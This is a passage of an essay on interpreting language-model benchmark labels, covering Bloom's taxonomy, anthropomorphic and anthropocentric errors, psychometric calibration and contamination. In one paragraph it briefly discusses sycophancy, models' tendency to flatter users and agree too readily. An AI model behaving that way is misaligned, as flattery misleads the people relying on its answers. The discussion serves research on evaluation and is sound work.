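- Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals, and answers to fit questions, can reason.

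If the observation is right, these connections lead from a simple question about France to knowledge, belief, goals and reasoning.

To support the observation, Cappelen and Dever argue that people are very good at detecting minds. We hardly ever conclude that a pavement has beliefs or that the person we're talking to has none, and they would put our reliability well above 99 per cent. Many people have talked to language models at length and judged that the models answer them, and Cappelen and Dever think we should accept this evidence unless something counts against it. They say that the obvious counterexample, the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, fooled people only briefly. A company vice-president who didn't know he was talking to ELIZA called the conversation ridiculous after four of its sentences.

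This record may not carry over to language models. Most of the minds we have detected belonged to people and animals, whose brains have much in common, so the record is weak evidence about a machine that talks like a person but works differently. Cappelen and Dever reply that we don't seem to rely on recognising a human body, since readers easily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures that look nothing like us. But authors write those creatures to have thoughts, so the example does not test whether we can tell when thoughts are missing. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions, which is another reason to doubt that the figure of 99 per cent applies to them.

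Cappelen and Dever argue that testing students to find out what they know makes sense only if correct answers are evidence of knowledge. This example applies directly to benchmarks. They add that if a model's correct answers did not come from knowledge, its success would look like an unexplained fluke and we would have no reason to consult it again.

There are other explanations, however. For example, a model that answers with a country's most frequently mentioned city gets many capitals right, and not by luck. Cappelen and Dever can accept this, because they say that any of these connections can fail when there is evidence against it, such as the answer "Sydney" for Australia.

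### Block's lookup table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine to challenge any argument that infers intelligence from behaviour. Programmers write down every possible conversation of a certain length in which the machine's side is sensible, and store them in a table. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person. Block concluded that it would have no intelligence of its own, because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. On this view, whether a reply is intelligent depends partly on how the machine produces it.

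Language models do not work like Block's table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no physical machine could store a reply to each input. Millière and Buckner add that models memorise some passages word for word, but can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text that is not in their training data. Anyone who talks to a model at length can therefore be confident that it is not using Block's table, but it could still be using many other processes, including combinations of shortcuts that work well on familiar questions.

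The table is a more serious problem for someone who thinks that understanding is just behaving in the right way. They have to either accept that the table would understand, or add a condition about how a system produces its answers and so give up the claim that behaviour alone is enough.

Cappelen and Dever avoid this choice by treating behaviour as evidence of understanding, not as understanding itself. They compare the case to finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand. Jones may be innocent, but it is still reasonable to suspect him. In the same way, the mere possibility of a machine that talks well without understanding does not cancel the evidence that ChatGPT understands. A sceptic has to identify a feature that understanding requires and show that language models lack it.

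This is a good reply to Block if the only question is whether it is reasonable to say that a model understands, but it does not support the process claim. Cappelen and Dever write that their answers to the philosophical questions don't depend on any details of how ChatGPT works inside. They would therefore say the same about two models that behave identically in conversation but work differently inside, so their conclusion cannot show how either model reaches its answers.

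The defence can support the word "understands" in a behavioural sense. Someone who says that a model understands questions about geography can mean that it answers them in many forms, explains its answers, handles follow-up questions and corrects its mistakes. This is a broad claim about ability, and people can rely on it when deciding what to ask the model. Cappelen and Dever go further and say that the model has beliefs and goals. Neither view supports the claim that a model which does well on "analyse" tasks reaches its answers by breaking the material into parts and working out how they relate.

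A benchmark profile is also weaker evidence than the conversations this defence relies on. Most of Huber and Niklaus's tasks require one short answer and allow no follow-up, so a score of 0.68 on "understand" doesn't show whether the model could explain itself or accept a correction. An evaluator who wanted to use the defence would need something closer to an oral exam. Cappelen and Dever themselves distrust benchmarks for this purpose, arguing that a model's mind may be very unlike ours and that tests designed for human minds would then be the wrong way to measure it.

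## Anthropomorphic reading and the opposite error

Some researchers argue against applying human psychological words to a model without fresh evidence that they fit, because its mind may be very unlike ours. They want to prevent anthropomorphic reading, which means assuming without separate evidence that a word like "understand" implies the human process behind it. The opposite error, anthropocentric bias, is judging a model incompetent because it fails for incidental reasons or succeeds by a method unlike the human one.

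### Naming a routine "understand"

Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers for naming parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts would do. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to show, and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince people that G0034 does some part of understanding. Paine (2009), in a blog post named after the paper, notes that McDermott admitted to making the same mistakes himself.

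McDermott's advice also applies to task labels. If Huber and Niklaus had called their "analyse" tasks "group 4", GPT-4's score would have been the same, but nobody would have concluded from the name that GPT-4 breaks material into parts. Readers would have had to look at the tasks to find out what GPT-4 was good at.

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extended the criticism to the names of benchmarks, such as the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When models overtook the human scores on tests like these, newspapers reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell objected that the benchmarks tested only narrow versions of the skills they are named after, and that many of them let models succeed through statistical shortcuts. Mitchell also argued that such words mislead the public and can unconsciously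 shape how experts think about their own systems, even if researchers mean them as shorthand and know that a program doesn't read as people do.

A benchmark's name can correctly describe the task, since a person may well need to comprehend a passage to answer questions about it. But it is wishful to use that name to describe a system just because it passed the test.

### Tests as calibrated instruments

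Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat this worry as a problem of measurement. They compare testing a language model's personality to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might show zero, but that would not mean the robot had died, because a robot has no heartbeat to measure.

Their main example is a questionnaire for the "Big Five" personality traits, which include extraversion and open-mindedness. Psychologists write statements they expect to reflect a trait, then ask a sample of people from a defined population, here English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, how far they agree with each one. They use the answers to estimate how strongly responses to each statement depend on the trait, drop or rewrite weak statements, and repeat the process. Only then can they use a score to describe a person from that population or predict how that person will behave.

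Estimates of how well a questionnaire measures a psychological trait come from testing people, so they may not hold for a language model. The trait itself may not apply to models either, because psychologists identified it by studying people, who have bodies and social lives. The questionnaire will still give the model a score, but Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to treat that score as a measure of the human trait without testing again whether the trait and the questionnaire work for models.

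They express the link between trait and answer in a simple equation:

*X*ᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

*X*ᵢ is a person's answer to statement *i*, ξ is their true level of the trait, αᵢ is a constant and εᵢ is random noise. The factor loading λᵢ is how much the answer changes when the trait changes. Comparing two groups requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. If they don't, either the test is flawed or the trait is different in the two groups.

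Sühr and colleagues checked this by giving GPT-4 the whole questionnaire 100 times. The statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading on open-mindedness of 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 for GPT-4. The square of a standardised loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained 36 per cent of the variation in people's answers and about 6 per cent in GPT-4's. They had to leave out 18 other statements because GPT-4's answer to each one never changed.

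This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because the human figures describe differences between people, while the GPT-4 figures describe differences between repeated answers from one model. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the small changes in their answers probably wouldn't follow the Big Five either. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is disputable, but report that they did not find measurement invariance in earlier versions either, including some where the model answered as various invented people.

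They also give a simpler argument against relying on similar averages. Human averages on this questionnaire lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some statements are reversed, so agreeing with them lowers the score. Suppose half are reversed and a model answers 4 to everything. The reversed answers count as 2, so the model averages 3 and its personality looks human, even though its answers didn't depend on what any statement means.

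The problem with personality tests applies only partly to benchmarks with task labels. A personality statement has no correct answer, so its score can't be interpreted without the calibration. Law questions have correct answers, so getting 90 out of 100 right is a fact about the model, whoever the exam was for. The calibration matters for inferring from the score what else the test-taker can do. Bloom's taxonomy is a set of definitions and has no factor loadings to transfer, but its categories describe what students do, so it is still uncertain whether they fit models.

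Even comparisons between models can be misleading. MMLU, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so developers can raise a model's overall average by training it further on law. Sühr and colleagues find it absurd to say that this raises the model's general intelligence, but they don't object to using benchmarks to rank models.

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop tests for models from scratch, using the statistical methods that psychologists use for people. Zhuang et al. (2025), in a different paper also shortened to *Position*, argue that AI evaluation should adopt psychometrics, the science of human testing, to estimate the traits behind a model's scores. The two recommendations are largely compatible, because evaluators can use psychologists' methods without using tests calibrated on people.

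### Human-like assumptions in research

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often researchers describe their systems as if they were people. They used AnthroScore, a method that hides the name of the system in a sentence and has a small language model, RoBERTa, estimate which pronoun could replace it:

*A* = log (*P*(he or she) / *P*(it))

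If RoBERTa gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.06 and "it" a probability of 0.03, *A* is log 2, or about 0.69. A value above zero means the sentence describes the system more like a person than a thing. Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if it had at least one such sentence.

| Abstracts | Period | Share at the start | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science papers mentioning a system, network or model (158,847) | January 2023 to December 2024 | 34% | 40% |
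| Those that mention language models | January 2023 to December 2024 | Over 40% | 48% |
| Papers on language technology (41,836) | 2007 to 2022 | 5% | 11% |

The verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences include "understand" and "mislead", but also "achieve", "train" and "prompt". The method therefore gives high scores to some ordinary technical writing, and part of the rise may come from new technical vocabulary. An author can also write that a model "learns" without believing that it learns as a child does.

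Ibrahim and Cheng focus more on the assumptions behind the words and describe five: that human-like methods are the best way to train models, that models need to reason about human values to be safe, that evaluators should measure abilities in human-like ways, that human intentions explain human-like behaviour, and that talking to a model works like talking to a person. They support these with selected examples, so the figures in the table don't show how common each assumption is. They want researchers to try other approaches as well as human comparisons, which helped inspire useful techniques such as asking a model to work step by step.

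### Why fluent language invites the reading

Until recently, only people could hold long and varied conversations. In their review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that we therefore treat language as a sign of the beliefs and intentions of whoever produced it. They compare this to seeing faces in clouds and call it "linguistic pareidolia". Coherent text that refers to its author as "I" and responds to what we said gives a strong impression of a mind, even when we know a computer produced it.

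Grammar may also encourage anthropomorphic reading. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb "says" presents ChatGPT as a speaker who means something. People also attribute minds to much simpler things. In a classic experiment, people who watched a film of moving geometric shapes described a chase, a fight and an escape.

Freire and colleagues answer Cappelen and Dever's comparison with ELIZA by arguing that ChatGPT may seem to understand for longer simply because a better program produces a more durable illusion. The impression would last whether or not ChatGPT understands, so its duration can't settle the question.

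### Three harms

The most direct harm of anthropomorphic reading is misplaced trust. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who attributed more knowledge, memory and reasoning to ChatGPT were more likely to take its advice. People who attributed more emotion to it were slightly less likely to do so. The study doesn't show that the attributions caused the trust, but task labels like "remember" and "analyse" suggest the kind of capacities that were associated with it.

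Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, who could consult an AI assistant while they solved reasoning puzzles. Good advice improved their scores, and bad advice left them worse off than people without an assistant. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to wrong answers. Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like descriptions of the assistant made any difference, so their experiments show that misplaced trust can lower scores but do not show what causes that trust.

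Sühr and colleagues connect this harm to professional exams, arguing that reports that GPT-4 had passed the bar exam encouraged people to trust it with legal work. A judge in Wyoming later sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had made up. There is no evidence that those lawyers relied on the exam result, but the incident shows why the calibration matters. Someone who has passed the bar exam can normally be expected not to invent cases, so the exam doesn't need to test for it.

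People who expect a model to work like a person will also look for its failures in the wrong places. Sühr and colleagues, and Ibrahim and Cheng, both cite McCoy and colleagues, who found that language models did better when the correct answer was common text than when it was rare. McCoy and colleagues found traces of this even in o1, a 2024 OpenAI model trained to reason. A person who can reverse a list of words will usually manage whether or not the result is a sensible sentence, so someone designing a test for people has little reason to include both kinds of list. An evaluator who reuses that test on a model could miss the cases where the model fails.

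The harm to research is harder to measure. Kambhampati and colleagues, whom Freire and colleagues cite, argue that calling a model's intermediate text its "thoughts" has led even experts to overestimate models and follow questionable lines of research. Ibrahim and Cheng give the example of sycophancy, models' tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Researchers who think of this as a weakness of character may try to fix it with instructions about independence and self-assertion, and neglect other remedies. These arguments are plausible, but nobody has compared how much progress researchers make with and without human terms for models.

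### Failures with incidental causes

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, accept that anthropomorphic reading is a mistake but think that fighting it has encouraged the opposite mistake. They distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a task, from competence, which is its capacity to do well under fair conditions. A student who cheats performs well without being competent, while one who knows the subject but panics in the exam performs badly despite being competent.

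When psychologists test people, they allow that someone may succeed without the competence being tested or fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf say that researchers who study language models doubt that success shows competence, but readily conclude from failure that a model lacks it. This is too sweeping, since the makers of benchmark profiles routinely infer abilities from high scores. But anyone who calls a model weak at "analyse" because of its low scores is making the inference from failure that Millière and Rathkopf criticise.

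Auxiliary oversight means overlooking the possibility that something incidental caused a model's failure. An experiment by Hu and Frank shows how it happens. They tested whether models were sensitive to English grammar, using pairs of sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In one version they asked the model which sentence was better and told it to reply with 1 or 2. In the other they asked nothing and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. Models often did better in the second version. A model could therefore favour the grammatical sentence and still fail the question, because the question also required an explicit judgement about grammar.

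Millière and Rathkopf call this extra demand incidental because judging sentences explicitly is a different ability from following the rules of grammar, and because the demand lowers the score.

Testing people and models under unequal conditions can have the same effect. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching subjects and verbs across nested clauses, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old". But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback that the models had not. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

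A model may also fail because it has too little computation available. Millière and Rathkopf tested an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". With only a few repetitions, the model preferred the wrong answer, "jars", but with more it preferred "glow sticks". Its parameters were the same in both cases, so the mistake did not show that it was unable to solve the problem.

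The remaining cause they describe lies inside the model. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network developed a general method that could solve new sums, but it still got them wrong until later training removed the answers it had memorised earlier, which interfered with that method.

### Can this excuse any failure?

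If evaluators may blame incidental factors for failures, they could in principle explain away every bad result. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute that shows this danger. Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that language models could match or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABD, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models of the time did badly without a tool.

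Whether counting is incidental here depends on what "reasoning by analogy" includes. If it includes finding the next letter in an unfamiliar order, the failure counts against the model. An evaluator who thinks counting is incidental should be able to remove that difficulty without giving away the answer, for example by letting the model count with a program, and see whether the score recovers. Hu and Frank's comparison and Lampinen's examples both meet this standard. Without such a test, an incidental cause is only a possible explanation for the failure.

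The word "competent" can also mislead people who use the model. If a hospital's software always requires answers in a format that makes the model fail, patients gain nothing from the competence it would show in another format. A claim about a model's ability therefore needs to include the conditions under which the model succeeds.

### Methods unlike ours

The other error that Millière and Rathkopf describe is mechanistic chauvinism, which is assuming that a model lacks real competence because it does not use the human method, however well it performs. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add even if people use a different method, just as a cash register can add even though it works in binary rather than decimal. A model that has only memorised many sums cannot add, because its method does not generalise to new ones.

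Millière and Rathkopf again take their experimental example from grammar. Hu and colleagues found that models' judgements of which sentences are acceptable closely match people's. Many linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky still deny that models have any real competence in grammar, because models are statistical systems trained to predict the next word. Millière and Rathkopf reply that studies of models' internal workings increasingly suggest that models represent how phrases fit inside other phrases, even if they compute this differently from what linguistic theories propose. If competence means having the particular mechanism that linguists attribute to people, models fail by definition, whatever experiments show.

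A critic might argue that human thought has to be the standard because it is the only undisputed example we have of thinking with language. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research should begin with human abilities, but they would use them as a guide to what to look for, not as a list of requirements. They expect researchers to revise the categories as they learn how models work, and perhaps to end up with quite different ones.

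### Where the two sides conflict

Both sides refuse to infer a human process from a good score. Millière and Rathkopf say that models can be right for the wrong reasons. Sühr and colleagues do not conclude that a model is incompetent when a human test doesn't fit it, and they even say that nobody can prove that models lack personality.

The main disagreement is about where to begin. Sühr and colleagues want evaluators to stop using human tests and develop new ones, while Millière and Rathkopf would start with human categories and correct them along the way. Millière and Rathkopf have the better case for exploring what a model can do, because a human memory task is a sensible first experiment even if "memory" turns out to be the wrong category. But publishing the result as a "memory" score favors Sühr and colleagues' position, since readers will take it to mean what it means for people.

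Sühr and colleagues say it doesn't matter why GPT-4's answers didn't track open-mindedness, because the statement is useless as a measure either way. That is true for someone deciding whether to use the questionnaire, but someone who wants to know what the model can do needs to know why the answers failed, including whether the cause was incidental.

An example shows how their arguments fit together. Suppose a lawyer looks for contradictions in a contract by sorting the clauses by topic and reading each group, while a model compares every pair of clauses. If the model finds the contradictions in many new kinds of contract, it has the ability, even though it works differently from the lawyer. If it succeeds only on contracts like those in its training data, it lacks the general ability, but the evidence is its failure on new contracts, not the strangeness of its method. Knowing the method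 is still useful because it suggests where to look for failures. For example, comparing pairs might miss a contradiction that appears only when three clauses are read together.

Some psychological words name a method, as "reasoning" does in Burnell and colleagues' definition. Someone can say without anthropocentric bias that a pattern matcher does not reason in that sense, but they show that bias if they conclude that it therefore cannot solve logic problems.

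## Whether a label correctly states what a task demands

Any conclusion drawn from a labelled score depends on the label being correct. If test-takers can answer the "analyse" questions without analysing anything, a high score on them shows nothing about analysis, however carefully the evaluator words the result. The educators who devised the taxonomy found test questions harder to label than educational goals. Their conditions for labelling a question are very hard to meet when the test-taker is a language model.

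### Bloom's conditions

Bloom, Engelhart and colleagues (1956) say in *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives* that they are classifying "the intended behavior of students", meaning how students should act, think or feel after a course of teaching. A label in the original taxonomy therefore records an aim, and Bloom and colleagues accept that what students actually do may differ from it in kind as well as in degree.

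To illustrate the difficulty, Bloom and colleagues describe two students who solve the same algebra problem. One remembers the solution from class, while the other has never seen the problem and works out the solution from general principles. Bloom and colleagues say we can tell the two apart only by comparing the problem with what each student has met before. When they tried to label a large number of test questions, they found they had to know or assume the students' earlier education every time.

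They therefore expect anyone who labels a test question to know, or at least assume, what teaching came before the test, and to try solving the question and note which mental processes this takes. They add that in a multiple-choice question, selecting the right option may take different processes from considering the wrong ones.

Bloom and colleagues state the assumptions behind their example questions. In one question, students read that people are most likely to get a severe sunburn between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m., and have to pick the explanations from eight statements, some of them false or irrelevant. Bloom and colleagues label this "application" because they assume the problem is new to the student. If a class had gone through it the day before, the same question would need only "knowledge", the category that became "remember" in 2001.

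The revised taxonomy kept this condition. According to *Revised Bloom's Taxonomy* (2018), a summary that quotes the taxonomy, a task can test the higher levels only if students cannot answer it correctly from memory alone. So the claim that a task demands analysis applies only to test-takers who have not already seen the answer.

### When the test-taker is a model

A teacher knows roughly what a class has covered, but evaluators often don't know what a language model was trained on, because many developers do not disclose the training data. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes the concern that developers have trained models on the questions meant to test them, since the benchmarks are available online. The sunburn question comes from a book published in 1946, and a scan of the 1956 handbook that reprints it is on the Internet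 Archive. A model given the question today may have been trained on it and on many explanations of why the midday sun burns.

Overlap between benchmark questions and training data inflates scores, which is the usual concern, but it can also make the labels wrong. If a model has stored the solution to an "analyse" question, it needs only recall to answer it. Benchmark makers normally give each question one label for all models, although developers train their models on different text. The same question could therefore require analysis from one model and recall from another. A higher score from the second model would not show that it was better at analysis.

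Conversely, a task labelled "remember" may require information the model has never encountered. Bloom and colleagues define knowledge as little more than remembering something in a form very close to the one in which the student first encountered it, so the test-taker must have encountered it before. *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of office tasks at the software company Atlassian, and its "remember" tasks include explaining acronyms from the company's internal documents. A model from another developer may never have seen those documents. If it explains an acronym correctly, it may have learned the acronym elsewhere or guessed from the letters.

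To label a task "remember", an evaluator therefore needs reason to think that the model has already seen the fact, whereas using any of the other five levels requires reason to think that it has not already seen the answer.

Bloom and colleagues recommended that labellers solve each question, but a person who does this learns only how one person can solve it, and a model may solve it differently. The labeller is often a model too. Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *From Remembering to Metacognition*, had a model label the questions in 23 benchmarks. They instructed it, in capital letters, not to solve the questions, and had it write out its reasons for each label instead. Letting the model solve the questions would help only if its written solutions accurately described how it had reached its answers, which needs separate evidence.

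### What people do with the same question

Labels don't reliably show which cognitive processes test-takers use, even when the test-takers are schoolchildren. Gierl (1997) asked 30 Grade 7 students to think aloud while they answered the questions on a mathematics test, then compared their processes with the ones the question writers had expected. The processes matched 53.7 per cent of the time.

This result is strong evidence against reading a label as a description of what students do. It bears less directly on whether the label correctly states what the question demands. If a student reached the right answer by an unexpected process, then the question did not demand the expected one. If the student got the answer wrong, the question may still have demanded the expected process, and the student failed to carry it out. The overall figure does not separate these cases. Students may also leave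 out steps when they think aloud, so some of the mismatches may come from incomplete reports.

*Understanding examinees' item responses through cognitive modeling of response accuracy* (Embretson, 2023) gives a clearer example of people succeeding in different ways. In the study, 748 young adults looked at drawings of unfolded cubes and chose the picture that showed each cube after folding. Embretson expected some people to fold and turn the cube in their minds, some to keep track in words of where each figure ended up, and some to guess, though the obvious label for the task would be something like "mentally rotate".

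A statistical model sorted the participants into four groups according to which questions they found hard. Two of the groups had clearly higher average ability than the others. In one of these, questions became harder the further the cube had to turn, as one would expect from people who rotate it mentally, but in the other the amount of rotation did not affect difficulty. The lowest-scoring group also answered fastest, which fits guessing. Embretson inferred the strategies from difficulty patterns and response times rather than observing them directly, but the results suggest that some people do the task well without mental rotation.

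Psychologists who study memory have argued about a similar problem for decades. According to *Attention, memory and consciousness* (Balota, 2026), Larry Jacoby held that no task is "process pure", so a test named after one process will usually involve others too. Suppose people study a list of words and later have to pick those words out of a new list. Recollecting that "river" was on the first list and just finding it familiar are different processes, but either can lead someone to the correct answer.

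In 1991, Jacoby published a way to estimate how much each process contributes. In one of his experiments, people first read some words and solved others as anagrams, and then heard a further set of words. For one test, they had to call any of these words "old". For the other, they had to call only the heard words "old". Consider a word they had read. If *R* is the probability of recollecting it and *F* is the probability that it feels familiar, and the two are independent, the probability of calling it "old" in the first test is

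*I* = *R* + *F* − *RF*

In the second test, people should reject that word. They call it "old" by mistake only if it feels familiar and they do not recollect where they met it, which has the probability

*E* = *F*(1 − *R*)

Subtracting *E* from *I* leaves *R*. For example, if people call 80 per cent of the read words "old" in the first test and 30 per cent in the second, *R* is 0.5 and *F* is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

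Critics objected to the assumption that recollection and familiarity are independent. Balota reports that Curran and Hintzman found correlations between the estimates of the two (*R* and *F*), while Jacoby and Shrout replied that averaging over words or people can produce such correlations. Considerable evidence also indicates that the two processes differ. In a review of 20 studies, including comparisons of full with divided attention and of younger with older adults, estimates of recollection changed by 0.24 on average and those of familiarity by only 0.002.

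Jacoby's argument is stronger against labels that name a specific process than against labels that name a broad category. A recognition test does not demand recollection, because familiarity can be enough. It may still demand memory of some kind, so Bloom's broad category "remember" can be correct. Ramos et al. call their memory tests "direct" and "indirect" because the usual names, "explicit" and "implicit", wrongly suggest that each kind of test corresponds to one kind of process.

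The higher levels are even less pure, because an "analyse" question may also require the test-taker to remember a fact and understand a sentence.

### What agreement between labellers can show

Benchmark makers often defend their labels by showing that several labellers agree. Even people who know the subject don't always agree closely. Monrad, Bibler Zaidi and colleagues (2021), in *Perspectives on multiple-choice questions using Bloom's taxonomy*, asked students, teaching staff and assessment experts to label 90 multiple-choice questions used in medical education. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.37 among both the students and the teaching staff, and 0.34 across all three groups.

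Zhang and colleagues report much higher agreement, but they counted a label as correct if it was no more than one level away from the other labeller's choice. Two labellers would therefore agree if one chose "understand" and the other chose "apply". By this measure, they report agreement of 0.90 to 0.97 between their model's labels and those of two other models and three human experts in every area, from mathematics to common sense.

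Under this rule, labellers can agree very often by chance. If two people choose at random among all six levels, there are 36 equally likely pairs of labels. The two labels are identical in six pairs and adjacent in ten, so the labellers agree in 16 of 36 cases, or 44 per cent. If they choose at random among only three adjacent levels, such as "understand", "apply" and "analyse", they agree in seven of nine cases, or 78 per cent. The last column below uses the formula for kappa to correct an observed agreement of 90 per cent for chance.

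| Levels in use | Chance of an identical label | Chance of agreement within one level | Kappa if observed agreement is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 17% | 44% | 0.82 |
| Four adjacent levels | 25% | 63% | 0.73 |
| Three adjacent levels | 33% | 78% | 0.55 |
| Two adjacent levels | 50% | 100% | Cannot be calculated |

Real labellers do not choose at random with equal probabilities, but uneven choices can raise chance agreement further. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied each benchmark's labels were with Simpson's index:

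*D* = 1 − Σ*p*ᵢ²

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of questions with label *i*, so *D* is the probability that two labels drawn at random will differ. *D* was only 0.294 for GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Two labellers who knew the proportions but never read the questions would therefore agree at least 71 per cent of the time, even without the allowance for neighbouring levels.

Zhang and colleagues call the one-level allowance an established principle in education. The allowance makes sense for roughly mapping which levels a benchmark covers, but it treats "remember" and "understand" as the same label. The difference between them matters most when a model may have seen the questions before. The revised taxonomy links "remember" to retaining what one has learned and the other five levels to using it in new situations.

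It is also unclear how many questions they checked, because they give the sample size as 800 in one place and as 10 per cent of the data, which would be about 24,700, in another. Huber and Niklaus's average weighted kappa of 0.63 is more informative because it corrects for chance.

Zhang and colleagues had all the labellers use the same definitions to make the labelling consistent. This reduces disagreement, but the labellers can still all make the same mistake.

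### Labels taken from the wording of a question

One example that Zhang and colleagues use to explain their labels contains such a mistake. In a multiple-choice question, a teacher has developed a class curriculum about getting on with other people. The test-taker has to say whether this shows that the teacher is a researcher, a developer of the curriculum or a facilitator of learning. The question is labelled "creating", with the explanation that the teacher generates an original plan.

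The teacher in the question creates something, but the test-taker only chooses a description of the teacher, which on any reasonable account doesn't require creating anything. The task could fall under "understand", since the revised taxonomy counts classifying examples as a form of understanding, or under "remember" for a student who had memorised a list of teachers' roles. A test-taker could also answer correctly just by noticing that "developed" and "curriculum" in the question match "developer of the curriculum" in the answer.

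The same confusion affects some of the questions that Zhang and colleagues produced themselves to train and test a model. One of their "create" questions asks whether the test-taker can construct an example in which a force causes no motion. Four examples follow, and the correct choice is a book resting on a table. "Construct" would be accurate if the test-taker had to come up with the book, but it is already one of the options.

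An example in their labelling instructions has a different fault. It labels a question about the capital of France as "remembering", even though the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" appears just before the question. A test-taker who knew nothing about France could copy the answer from that sentence instead of retrieving it from long-term memory.

These examples matter for the study's main finding, that existing benchmarks concentrate on the lower levels and largely neglect creative tasks. The finding may well be true, since multiple-choice questions leave little room for creating anything. But labels based on a question's topic or verb can hide a lack of creative tasks, because a benchmark could contain hundreds of questions labeled "create" without ever requiring a test-taker to produce something new.

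### The same activity under different labels

Labels can also be hard to judge because the categories are broad. Wang and colleagues sorted 14 office tasks by Bloom level. They put detecting toxic language in a chatbot's output under "understand", along with deciding whether customer feedback is positive, negative or neutral. Both tasks involve classifying a text by its meaning, which supports that label. But Wang and colleagues define toxicity by a list of criteria, including personal attacks, mockery, hate and threats, and the taxonomy puts judging by criteria under "evaluate". Zhang and colleagues use "evaluating" for a similar judgement, in which the test-taker decides whether two actions are clearly morally wrong.

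Summarising is a clearer example of the inconsistency. Wang and colleagues put it under "apply", but the definitions that Zhang and colleagues gave their labelling model list it as a form of understanding. Comparing "understand" scores from the two studies would therefore mean comparing different mixtures of tasks.

Whether detecting sentiment demands understanding also depends on which comments the test includes. A program that counts words such as "love" and "broken" could sort many comments correctly, but it would probably fail on "I love how it crashes every morning", where "love" is sarcastic. If a benchmark consists mostly of simple comments, its questions do not demand understanding in any strong sense, even though detecting sentiment sometimes does.

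Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write most of the reference answers and another automated step to judge their quality, and human experts reviewed those with low confidence scores. These checks help show whether the reference answers are right, but they don't test whether a task belongs under "understand".

### What would settle a demand claim

A claim that a task demands an operation covers every possible way of doing the task properly, so one counterexample disproves it. No number of successful tests can prove the claim, but it becomes more credible when people try hard to find a counterexample and fail. Evaluators should therefore spend less time asking labellers whether they agree and more time trying to answer the questions without the labelled operation.

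Evaluators first have to fix the test conditions and decide what counts as a proper answer. They can then try simple methods. For the question about the curriculum, a program could pick the option that shares the most words with the question. For sentiment, it could count positive and negative words. Evaluators could also hide the question and see whether the options alone reveal the answer. If any such method does much better than guessing across the benchmark, they should remove the questions it can solve or relabel them.

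People can also provide counterexamples. Evaluators could ask test-takers with different backgrounds to explain how they solved each question, as Gierl did, and examine correct answers reached in unexpected ways. Evidence from inside a model may help too. *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) offers a tool for auditing benchmarks by diagnosing how models do them. If a model solves a task without a certain operation, the task does not demand that operation. But another model or a person might be able to do without an operation that one model uses.

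Evaluators also need to check the training data, because a label above "remember" assumes that the answer is new to the model. The most direct check is to search the data for the question, including translations, rewordings and discussions of the solution. Unless the data is public, usually only the developer can do this. Finding a copy shows that the model could have remembered the answer, though it may still have worked it out. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because it can miss a problem with the same solution but different wording.

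When evaluators cannot search a model's training data, they can write new questions after training has ended and keep them private until the test. Even these questions may not be entirely new, because a writer may unknowingly repeat an old problem with different names and numbers. Evaluators can also reword published questions without changing their difficulty and compare the model's scores on the two versions. If the model does much worse on the reworded questions, it probably relied partly on memory for the originals.

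Bloom and colleagues tell a story about the philosopher John Dewey that shows how much a change of wording can reveal. Dewey asked a class what they would find if they dug a hole in the earth, and nobody answered. Their teacher told him he was asking the wrong question and asked the class for the state of the centre of the earth. The children replied together, "Igneous fusion."

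## What right and wrong answers can show about process

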